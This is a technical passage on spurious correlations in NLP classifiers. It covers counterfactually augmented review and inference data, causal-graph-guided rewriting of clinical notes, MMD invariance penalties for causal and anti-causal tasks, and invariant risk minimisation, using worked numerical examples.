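Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to edit IMDb film reviews until the opposite label applied. The edited reviews had to be coherent, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports movie and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers took about five minutes per edit and earned 65 cents for each. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and an edited version of each.

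A linear classifier (one that adds up a weight for each word) trained on the original reviews gave "horror" one of its most negative weights and "romance" one of its most positive. The editors had no reason to change either word, so in the combined set of original and edited reviews, every horror review appeared once with each label and the association vanished. The edited reviews alone lacked this balance, which is why Gardner and colleagues still found artifacts in them.

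A linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 85.1% of other originals correctly but only 54.3% of edited reviews. When edited copies replaced half of the training reviews, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. The same change took BERT from 90.2% to 88.5% on originals and from 86.1% to 95.1% on edited reviews. The small losses on originals would be expected if a model stopped using a clue that works in that data. The gains on edited reviews are weaker evidence than they appear, because the training set included edits from the same pool of workers. Those edits had a recognisable style, since a separate BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

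Reviews of things other than films make a better test, since most products on Amazon have no film genre. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the earlier comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Each model was trained on 3,400 reviews.

| Test texts | Linear, originals only | Linear, half edited | BERT, originals only | BERT, half edited |
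|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Tweets | 63.1% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.9% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

Training on the edited data gave better results in every comparison in the table, but the size of the gain depends on the balance of the test set. For another simple word-based classifier, the gain on Amazon reviews was 15.7 points in the first study and 4.3 points on the balanced set.

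### Why reversing the label might help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues offer a causal explanation, which they call speculative. Suppose that x₁ is a feature that determines the label, such as the reviewer's words of praise, and x₂ is one that doesn't, such as genre. A common cause z affects both:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise

A linear model that sees x₁ exactly will give x₂ no weight, because x₂ has nothing to add. But a model never reads praise perfectly, and the explanation treats this as measurement error in x₁. If the error has variance e and every other source of variation has variance 1, their formula gives these weights:

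weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2e), weight on x₂ = e / (3 + 2e)

The weights on praise and genre are 1 and 0 when e = 0, 0.6 and 0.2 when e = 1, and equal when e = 3. The model uses genre to compensate for praise it fails to detect in the wording. If an editor sets the praise independently of genre, genre gets no weight, even when the model detects praise poorly.

The same edit makes sense if the label causes the text. In that case, the researchers intervene on the label, and the editor writes the review that someone with the opposite opinion would have written. The edits remove the association with genre whichever way the causation runs. Researchers therefore need less causal knowledge, because they can hire editors without first settling the direction of causation in film reviews, on which specialists disagree.

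If this explanation is right, replacing the words that editors had changed with random words should push a model towards spurious features and hurt it most on new kinds of text, while replacing the other words should do relatively less harm there or even help. A linear classifier showed this pattern. Replacing the edited words lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on Yelp, whereas replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 13.6 points even when only the other words were replaced, but this was less than half its drop when the edited words were replaced. The pattern didn't appear when spans were picked automatically, from a model's attention or from the words that influenced it most, so the human editors seem to have contributed something that those methods couldn't extract from the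 model.

### The results on inference

The editors in the first study also worked on SNLI. For each of about 1,700 training pairs, they changed the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. With the originals, this made 8,300 pairs, and many hypotheses appeared with all three labels. A classifier that sees only hypotheses should learn little from such data. After training on it, one scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of unedited pairs. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.7%. BERT's accuracy on pairs with edited premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

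So the edits weakened the old shortcut. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether they also made a model better at inference on other datasets. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each model on MultiNLI. Training on the edited data gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on ordinary samples of equal size.

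One reason may be that small edits keep most of the original wording. The augmented set had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample. If writing a new pair takes a worker about as long as editing one, Huang and colleagues see "no obvious value" in paying for edits as training data under current procedures.

One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. Models trained with the edited pairs did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues guessed that the editors had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He found that a larger share of the hypotheses with negation words were contradictions once the edited pairs were included. Workers who had to produce contradictions had again used "no" and "not", as the caption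 writers had. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, a model trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Edits that cover too little

Joshi and He's main explanation is that only the features an edit changes remain predictive of the label. In their example, the premise has a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that two children are eating becomes a contradiction if an editor changes either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so a model has as much reason to ignore it as to ignore a spurious feature.

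The pizza grammar is a numerical example of this. When a tenth of the sentences contain a negation, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. If editors reverse the label of every sentence by changing the adjective, "delicious" is still positive 90% of the time in the combined data. If they instead add or remove "not", each "is delicious" gets a negative twin, "isn't delicious", and the word is positive exactly half of the time, just like "pizza". Both sets of edits correctly reverse the label with one small change, and editors choose between them without noticing. Eisenstein notes that one can balance a dataset so that either the negation or the adjective carries no information, and that choosing between these options requires a further reason.

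Joshi and He also prove a result for a simple linear model in which reliable and spurious features are equally informative during training. If editors change all the reliable features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If the features they change carry too small a share of the reliable signal, the model has a larger error than one trained without edits, measured on data where the spurious features have become useless, because ignoring the unedited reliable features adds more error than ignoring the spurious ones removes.

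Real edits showed the same pattern. Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. A model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that change a negation. A model trained on ordinary pairs scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negation edits. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they included more types of edit without enlarging the training set.

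This partly reconciles the results for film reviews with those for inference pairs. A review has dozens of places where an edit could change the verdict, and when two workers edited the same review, their choices overlapped by only about a quarter. A hypothesis is one short sentence with few places to edit, so the edits probably covered the ways of reversing an answer less well.

The tests differ as well. The sentiment models moved from film reviews to appliance reviews and tweets, where film genre doesn't help predict sentiment. MultiNLI took its premises from new sources, but workers wrote its hypotheses under a procedure much like SNLI's, so some of the same shortcuts may still work there. Where they do, a model that has unlearned them has no advantage. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues similarly note that genre might still predict sentiment if a model moved from book reviews to audiobook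 reviews.

Counterfactual edits seem to help less when a model has stronger pretraining. With small training sets of equal size, edited pairs raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Edited SNLI pairs were also better than ordinary ones only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that a large ordinary sample already contains a wide range of useful features, while further edits mostly repeat the same few changes. The difference in pretraining between BERT and RoBERTa is small, and comparing them doesn't show how such edits would affect today's much larger models.

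### Edits guided by a causal graph

Manual editing is slow, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested four systems, dating from 2017 to 2020, that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and the reverse. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% when trained with human edits, 80.0% when trained on original reviews only, and between 61.8% and 78.4% when trained with automatic edits. On the tweets, training with edits from two of the four systems worked better than training on the original reviews only, but neither system matched the human editors.

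Large language models write far better than those systems did, but fluent text isn't necessarily the right counterfactual. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph to decide what the model should change and what input to give it. The task is to predict a patient's condition (Y) from a clinical note (X). The attribute to change is the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so writing style predicts the diagnosis. The method aims to generate the note that each of the other caregivers would have written about the same patient.

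In their graph, the condition produces the clinical facts in the note, and those facts and the caregiver's style together produce the text. They assume that the relationship between caregiver and condition can change in any way at a new hospital, but that everything else stays the same. Under these assumptions, the best classifier for data in which caregiver and condition are unrelated also has the best worst-case accuracy across all such hospitals. If the rewritten notes were perfect, averaging the loss over every patient and every caregiver would be equivalent to training on data in which the two are unrelated.

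The graph has no arrow from the caregiver to the clinical facts, which is a substantial claim. If a cardiologist hears a heart murmur that a general practitioner would have missed, the murmur is part of what the caregiver contributed, and a rewrite that keeps it isn't the note the general practitioner would have written.

A generator can also mistake content for style. Suppose that one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while another rarely does. A language model that has studied only the first caregiver's notes may conclude that blood pressure is part of the style, and invent a reading when it rewrites the second caregiver's note. Feder, Wald and colleagues therefore use other information from the patient's record, M, such as vital signs. They assume

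X(c) ⊥ C | M

where C is the caregiver who actually wrote the note and X(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written. Among patients with the same M, in other words, it mustn't matter to the content of these potential notes who happened to be assigned to whom. They also assume that every caregiver sees patients of every kind that M distinguishes. No statistic of the notes can confirm the first assumption. It takes someone who knows how the hospital assigns its patients.

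In one version of the method, a language model rewrites the original note in the style of caregiver c, using a prompt that includes notes c wrote about patients with similar records and the same diagnosis. Another version works on numerical representations of the notes. It starts from an earlier note about the patient and adds the change seen in comparable cases where caregiver c took over. This assumes that the notes would otherwise have developed in parallel. Economists use the same reasoning, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effect of a policy.

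Feder, Wald and colleagues argue that accurately rewriting notes makes better use of limited data than giving more weight to the rare combinations of caregiver and condition. Suppose that of 500 patients with a condition, caregiver A sees 490 and B sees 10, and that for 500 patients without it the numbers are reversed. To make the two caregivers equally common in both groups, each of the 20 unusual notes needs a weight of 25 and each of the others about 0.5. By a standard formula, the weighted set is then worth only about 78 equally weighted notes, because those 20 carry half the total weight. Rewriting every note in the other caregiver's style still draws on the clinical facts from all 1,000 patients.

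This advantage holds only if the rewritten notes are accurate. Reweighting uses only notes that real people wrote, while every error in a rewrite enters training with a label treated as certain. With only 10 notes to show how caregiver A writes about healthy patients, a language model may not learn that style well either. Still, in experiments with clinical notes and partly artificial data, the method predicted better on data unlike the training set than existing algorithms for learning invariant models. These results support the combination of graph, patient records and language model as a whole, in a setting where the researchers knew a good deal about how the notes were produced.

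### The generator's own habits

Language models now also write edits that change an example's label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines such edits with balanced sampling for natural language inference. The model's repeated patterns can then replace those of human editors. When GPT-4 wrote new sentences for Proebsting and Poliak, it kept producing people "swimming in a pool", and a model editing existing sentences could repeat itself in the same way when it needs a contradiction. Feder and colleagues warned of this problem in their survey, noting that people or programs told to avoid negation may find another shortcut.

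A generator's habits do damage when they depend on the label. If a generator adds "overall" to one in five of its rewrites whatever the label, the word carries no information about the label, but if it adds the word only when it makes a review negative, it introduces a new artifact into the data. Label edits encourage label-dependent habits because the generator is always given the target label. Attribute edits are safer but can still introduce artifacts. In Feder, Wald and colleagues' prompts, the sample notes come from patients with the same diagnosis as the original, which helps to separate style from illness. But if the language model copies a symptom from a sample note, it adds evidence for the diagnosis that the original note didn't contain, and the rewritten notes will make the diagnosis look easier than it is.

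Researchers have begun to restrict the edits a generator may make. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) uses two models to rewrite clinical notes. A small model trained on medical text marks the terms that must not change, and a larger general model rewrites the rest. A causal graph drawn from the medical literature determines which kinds of terms to preserve, so this knowledge comes from outside both models. *UNMASK* (2026) uses edits to check a suspected shortcut. Its prompt for GPT-4o lists other known spurious patterns that the rewrite must not introduce. The prompt also forbids replacing a suspect phrase with a near-synonym, which it calls the naive fix.

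Such a list can only contain patterns that someone has already found. To look for others, researchers can use checks that take little effort and need no causal model, such as training a classifier on the hypotheses alone or running Gardner and colleagues' word test on the edited texts. These checks would have detected the swimming pool pattern. They would also flag "delicious" in a good set of edited restaurant reviews, and someone who knows the task would have to decide that the word can stay.

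## Regularisers derived from the causal structure

Editing texts is slow, and some attributes, such as the sentiment of a long review, are hard to edit cleanly. Veitch and colleagues developed a method that instead uses unedited training texts, each with a recorded value of the attribute Z, such as the genre of the film under review. A penalty added to the training loss discourages certain associations between the model's predictions and Z. The right penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, so the analyst must know the causal direction first.

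### What invariance implies in ordinary data

A counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on X_Z^⊥, the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. If that part is independent of Z in the data, the predictions are too, and anyone with a record of Z can check this without counterfactual texts.

For the anti-causal direction, suppose that viewers like 80% of the comedies they review and 40% of the horror films. An invariant classifier uses only the praise in a review, and it predicts "positive" for 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. It then predicts "positive" for 74% of the comedy reviews (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42% of the horror reviews (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). Its predictions are associated with genre because the true labels are associated with genre. Within each label, the rate of "positive" predictions is the same for both genres, at 90% for positive reviews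 and 10% for negative ones. In the causal graph, the only open path between the praise and the genre runs through the label, and comparing reviews with the same label blocks it. The condition is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that predictions are independent of Z among texts with the same label.

When the text produces the label and a common cause links Z to Y, the condition is instead f(X) ⊥ Z, meaning that the predictions are independent of Z without conditioning on the label. Suppose that half of a shop's reviews are about books and half about shoes, and that half of each kind give detailed reasons. The book reviews are warm and the shoe reviews are cold. Book buyers vote for every review as helpful, while shoe buyers vote only for detailed ones. A classifier that predicts helpfulness from detail alone answers "helpful" for half of the warm reviews and half of the cold ones, so it satisfies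 the condition. But if we compare only the reviews that readers found helpful, its predictions are associated with warmth. It accepts half of the warm ones and all of the cold ones, because a cold review had to be detailed to get votes.

Selection also changes which independence condition is appropriate. Suppose that warmth doesn't influence votes, that detail does, and that an archive keeps every warm review but keeps a cold one only if readers voted for it. The cold reviews in the archive will then be more detailed on average, so a classifier that uses only detail will violate f(X) ⊥ Z. Among the reviews with votes, detail is equally common in warm and cold reviews, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds. If warmth also attracted votes, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y would fail too, because a cold review would need more detail to get its votes. Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association to be purely spurious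 in this case.

Their Theorem 3.2 states the three results for any counterfactually invariant predictor:

| How the data arose | Condition that follows |
|---|---|
| The label produces the text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| The text produces the label; Y and Z may be confounded, but there is no selection on them | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text produces the label; there may be selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

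The theorem gives no condition for data in which the text produces the label and both confounding and selection are at work.

### The two penalties

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a number that training can reduce. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It takes a large family of smooth functions, compares the average of each function under the two distributions, and reports the largest difference. With the kind of function they chose, the distance is zero only if the distributions are the same. For a binary Y and Z, the penalties are

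marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

conditional penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1) )

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times one of the penalties. The marginal penalty compares the model's scores for warm reviews with its scores for cold ones. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately within helpful and unhelpful reviews. Other ways of enforcing independence could also work in principle, such as training a second model to predict Z from the first model's predictions and rewarding the first when the second fails.

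This takes less work than the penalty on edited pairs in Garg and colleagues' toxicity experiment, because nobody has to write a second version of any comment. But it takes more causal knowledge, because the penalty on edited pairs doesn't require knowing whether the text or the label came first.

### Why an analyst can't simply use both

Veitch and colleagues call the two conditions "generally incompatible", which is a problem for an analyst who doesn't know the causal direction and might want to impose both for safety. With two labels, a short calculation shows how badly the conditions conflict.

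Let r₁ be the share of positive texts that the model calls positive, and r₀ the share of negative texts that it calls positive. If the conditional condition holds, these shares are the same for both values of Z, so

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = z) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) · P(Y = 1 | Z = z)

The marginal condition requires the left side to be the same for z = 0 and z = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

(r₁ − r₀) · [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] = 0

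If Y and Z are correlated, the bracket isn't zero, so r₁ must equal r₀. The model then calls positive and negative texts positive equally often, so its answers carry no information about the label. For a model that gives probabilities, the same argument applies to the share of scores above each possible threshold. In the film example, r₁ − r₀ is 0.8 and the bracket is 0.4. Their product, 0.32, is the gap between 74% and 42%. A classifier that treats the genres alike within each label can close this gap only if r₁ equals r₀.

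The constraint is slightly looser with three labels. Suppose that negation raises the share of contradictions from 30% to 60% and lowers the shares of entailed and neutral pairs from 35% to 20% each. For each answer, the rate at which the model gives it to contradictions must then equal the average of its rates for entailed and neutral pairs. The model could still tell entailed pairs from neutral ones, but on average it would answer "contradiction" as often for those pairs as for real contradictions.

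A perfect classifier always meets the conditional requirement, because it gives all texts with the same label the same answer. It cannot meet the marginal one when Y and Z are correlated. To give comedies and horror films the same share of positive answers, say 60%, an otherwise perfect classifier would have to label a quarter of the praised comedies negative and a third of the panned horror films positive. To do that, it has to recognise the genre. So applying the marginal penalty to the wrong kind of data can push a model to use the attribute it was meant to ignore.

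The same two conditions appear in research on fairness, where Z is an attribute like sex or race. Fairness researchers call the marginal condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds, and counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues suggest that someone whose basic aim is counterfactual fairness could use the causal structure to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

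### Models that meet the condition without being invariant

By Theorem 3.2, every invariant predictor meets the condition for its causal structure, but a predictor can meet the condition without being invariant.

One reason is that the conditions apply to whole distributions, while invariance must hold for each text. Suppose that half of the warm reviews and half of the cold ones are detailed, and that a model predicts "helpful" for the detailed warm reviews and for the cold reviews that lack detail. It predicts "helpful" for half of each group, so the marginal penalty is zero. Yet changing the sentiment of any review reverses the prediction. The ordinary loss discourages this rule because it is inaccurate, but it may not rule out milder versions.

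Other gaps come from what the data leave out. A model trained on reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants may meet the condition for those two cuisines and still change its predictions when the cuisine is Thai. An unrecorded common cause of Z and the text can also hide an effect. For example, if cheerful people write warmly and briefly, a model could raise its score for warmth and lower it for brevity, and the two adjustments would cancel out in the data. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of data without counterfactuals.

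### Experiments on reviews and inference pairs

To see whether the penalties produce invariance anyway, Veitch and colleagues first built data in which they could generate true counterfactuals. They took the opening words of Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and set Z for each review by a coin toss. Z determined whether common words like "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", so swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual. The label was whether the review gave four or five stars, and they picked reviews so that the label matched Z only 30% of the time. A model could therefore gain accuracy by using the suffixes. The data is anti-causal because reviewers write to explain a rating.

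Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the matching conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low. This agrees with the calculation above, since a model that gives nearly every review the same score passes any invariance test.

They then used real attributes. Z, a stand-in for sentiment, was whether the reviewer gave one or two stars or four or five. For the causal task, Y was whether readers found the review helpful. For the anti-causal task, Y was whether the product carried the tag "Clothing". To stress-test the models, they used fixed lists to swap positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa.

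In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was when trained without a penalty. Veitch and colleagues call this effect strange and don't explain it. A likely reason is that, as in the film example, a model can equalise its average scores for two groups by detecting the group and correcting for it.

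The next test changed the strength of the correlation. In training, 30% of the warm reviews and 70% of the cold ones had the positive label. In the test sets, the share for warm reviews varied, reaching as high as 80%. The unpenalised models' accuracy fell steeply as the correlation reversed, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty did better under the changed conditions but somewhat worse under the training conditions, where the correlation was still useful.

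The researchers created these correlations themselves. For the anti-causal task they selected reviews, and for the causal task they set different vote thresholds for counting warm and cold reviews as helpful. They therefore knew the structure of the data, which an analyst using someone else's dataset may have to guess. The models were also all versions of BERT.

In MultiNLI, negation words correlate with contradiction, and nobody planted this correlation. Veitch and colleagues treat the dataset as anti-causal because the workers wrote sentences to fit a label. They grouped the pairs by label and by the presence of negation, and measured each model's accuracy on its worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model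 gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

The conditional penalty discourages a model from making different errors on pairs with and without negation, which is a sensible aim here. It doesn't enforce strict counterfactual invariance to negation, which would be the wrong aim because "not" is a necessary feature. A model that used "not" perfectly would incur no penalty. The result is good evidence for the penalty but weaker evidence for the theory of invariance behind it.

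### What invariance buys when the data change

An invariant model is useful in a new setting only if the relation it has learned still holds there. Veitch and colleagues prove that it does for "causally compatible" distributions, which share the causal graph and the overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links Y to Z. For example, books may be rare in the training data and common later, or the training data may cover only popular films and the new data all films.

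Theorem 4.2 states that the most accurate invariant predictor in the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor in every compatible distribution, for the two usual loss functions. It holds under any of three conditions:

- The label produces the text.
- The text produces the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text produces the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the text.

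The proof for the first case is short. The best invariant predictor estimates the probability of each label from X_Z^⊥ alone, and by Bayes' rule

P(Y | X_Z^⊥) ∝ P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) · P(Y)

How a satisfied viewer expresses praise doesn't depend on the mix of genres, so the first factor stays the same. The second factor stays the same by assumption. The best predictor therefore doesn't change either. If the overall share of positive reviews changes, the guarantee no longer applies.

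The additivity required by the third condition is demanding. Suppose that detail raises the chance of a helpful vote by 40 percentage points for a book review and not at all for a shoe review. Its average effect is then 20 points in a shop where half of the reviews are about books, and 4 points in a shop where a tenth are. A model trained on one shop's reviews will therefore learn the wrong effect of detail for the other, even if it ignores sentiment and readers' tastes are the same in both.

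Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with one another. They can perform worse than other predictors, as in the case of the enthusiastic reviewers who write in more detail, and Theorem 4.4 makes this precise. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text consists of a single feature that is present exactly when Y and Z are both 1. This could be a phrase like "laughed until I cried" that occurs in every positive review of a comedy and nowhere else. In any compatible dataset, a review with this phrase is certain to be positive. But an invariant predictor has to ignore the phrase, because it would disappear if the film were a horror film, so the predictor must give every review the same probability of being positive.

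If the association is purely spurious, no such feature exists. For the invariant predictor to do best in the worst case, the conditions of Theorem 4.2 must also hold, and each value of Z that occurs must occur with more than one label. The invariant predictor then does best because any predictor that gains from Z in one distribution will lose in another where the association is reversed. This guarantee concerns the worst case, so it is most useful to someone who expects a reversal. A shop whose mix of products never changes would lose accuracy by using the invariant predictor and gain no benefit.

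### How hard the causal direction is to settle

Everything above depends on whether the text or the label came first, which is clear for some tasks. Jin and colleagues classify summarisation and grammatical parsing as causal, because someone produces the summary or parse from existing text. Guessing an attribute of the writer, such as age, is anti-causal.

For other tasks, such as guessing an author's intention, the causal direction depends on how the data was collected. In the SQuAD dataset, annotators read Wikipedia passages and then wrote questions about them, so the answers came before the questions. In Natural Questions, people typed questions into a search engine, and annotators found the answers later. Jin and colleagues therefore class question answering as anti-causal in SQuAD and causal in Natural Questions. Researchers often combine such datasets without considering causal direction.

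A third difficulty is that a single dataset can have more than one causal story. Eisenstein notes that a writer may have had the label in mind, which makes the text its effect, but that an annotator has to read the text to arrive at a label whatever the writer intended. He treats the text as the cause in his illustrative pizza grammar, while a paper he also worked on treats a different dataset, MultiNLI, as anti-causal. Both stories can also be true of the same sentence pair, as in SNLI's test set, where writers started from a label and readers then voted on it. The writing process makes the text an effect of the label and so calls for the conditional penalty, but the voting, taken alone, makes the text the cause.

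The pizza grammar also shows that the causal direction isn't always enough to choose the penalty. In that grammar the text causes the label, so going by the table above, the marginal penalty would apply. Yet a perfect classifier that reads only the verb and the adjective labels 70% of the pizza sentences and 30% of the sushi sentences positive, so it violates f(X) ⊥ Z. If pizza and sushi are equally common, any classifier that satisfies this condition makes mistakes on at least 20% of sentences. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that when the text causes the label and there is no selection, the part of the text that Z doesn't influence is also statistically independent of Z. The grammar violates this assumption because a common cause links the food to the verdict within the text. Veitch and colleagues name the assumption as the main limitation of their work, and warn that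 where it fails, their method will throw away more information than it should.

Jin and colleagues tried to infer the causal direction from the data, using the principle of independent causal mechanisms. This principle holds that the process that produces a cause shares no information with the process that turns it into an effect. If so, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than the reverse. They tested this on six sets of translations in which they knew which text was the original. The causal order, with the original first, gave the shorter description in five. For English originals translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order.

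This result is promising for translation, where both sides are full sentences. Translation was chosen for this symmetry, which a review and its one-word label lack, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method would work for the tasks in this section. Confounding can also make the difference less clear.

Jin and colleagues also draw evidence from published experiments. If the text causes the label (a causal task), extra unlabelled texts shouldn't help a model much, because they carry information about the cause but not about how it produces the label. If the label causes the text (an anti-causal task), they may help. Unlabelled data improved scores by an average of 0.04 points across 55 results on causal tasks, compared with 1.70 points across 50 results on anti-causal tasks. The difference in averages is statistically significant, but the results for causal tasks had a standard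 deviation of more than four points, so the improvement on a single new dataset can't reliably show which kind of task it is. Jin and colleagues add that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others and that published results may be a biased selection.

The most reliable source for the causal direction is still the person who collected the data, who can record it in one line. Jin and colleagues recommend this for every new dataset, or for every example if a dataset mixes directions, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice. The direction takes almost no effort to record when someone is writing the instructions for annotators, and it may be impossible to recover years later.

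### Environments in place of a named attribute

The methods described so far require someone to name Z and record it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, instead requires a record of each example's environment, such as the hospital a note came from. The hope is that spurious features can be identified because they predict the label better in some environments than in others.

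The method looks for a representation Φ of the text such that one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′ for every e

Solving this exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, called IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

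minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient shows whether making all the predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose that a formatting feature matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another, and that a model relying on it is 80% confident in each prediction. The model is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. The gradients are about −0.14 and +0.14, and each adds about 0.02λ to the loss. If a symptom matches the diagnosis 75% of the time at both hospitals, a model relying on it can be 75% confident in each prediction and incur no penalty. With a large enough λ, training will favour the symptom, even though the formatting predicts the diagnosis better on average.

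An environment differs from an attribute Z. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews from several websites, where Z might be the star rating. A prediction of quality should ignore the rating, but it need not ignore every difference between websites. IRM instead requires knowing that the real relation between text and label is the same in all the sources and that the spurious one isn't. For the hospitals, this means assuming that a given set of symptoms indicates the same diagnosis everywhere.

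The practical version, IRMv1, has a further flaw in its restriction to a linear classifier, which can make it miss a natural invariance and generalise worse than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance? (2021)* shows this on simple problems close to the ones that motivated the method.

### How many environments, and how different

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski warned that the method may need a very large number of environments. With too few, a combination of spurious features can look invariant. Suppose hospital notes contain two spurious features, header length and the number of abbreviations. At hospital A, notes for patients with the condition average 2 units higher on the first feature and 1 unit higher on the second. At hospital B, the differences are 1 and 2. Each feature's relationship with the condition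 changes between hospitals, but the sum of the two features is 3 units higher at both. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, the sum looks exactly like an invariant feature.

A third hospital where both features rise by 1 would show that the sum is spurious, because the sum would rise by only 2 there. Two independent spurious features therefore take three hospitals, which is why Zhou and colleagues say there should be one more environment than there are spurious directions. The differences between environments must also point in enough different directions. If the increases at the third hospital were 3 and 0, the sum would still rise by 3, and the third hospital would reveal nothing new about it.

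Zhou and colleagues measure how much environments differ with a quantity γ, roughly the largest gap between two environments in the average value of a spurious feature, once the invariant features are fixed. In their linear model, and under further assumptions about the directions of the differences, the number of examples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are invariant and |E| the number of environments. Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. On artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method found from 20% to 100%. They advise anyone whose environments are too similar to look for different ones before collecting more text from the same sources.

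Before training, one can roughly check whether the environments are informative by calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. If the correlation varies widely for some predictive features and little for others, that suggests the environments are useful for training. But the check can't show that the stable features are the right ones, because a shortcut that all the environments share, such as annotators everywhere writing "not" for contradictions, will also look stable.

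Their experiments on photos are harder to interpret. In Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, moving from what the researchers call low diversity to high diversity raised accuracy on the worst group from 68% to 84% for ordinary training and from 74% to 86% for IRM. In this dataset, however, they made the change by removing a spurious correlation that all the environments had shared, and any method should improve when the shortcut disappears from the training data. The more informative comparison is between ordinary training on the better data, which reached 84%, and IRM on the worse data, which reached 74%.

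### The record of invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has not done well in controlled comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed it, built a set of tests for algorithms that learn from several environments. They found that ordinary training outperformed all the other algorithms when each was tuned with the same care. Their tests used only images, but Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, examined natural language inference, moving from artificial to real data in three steps.

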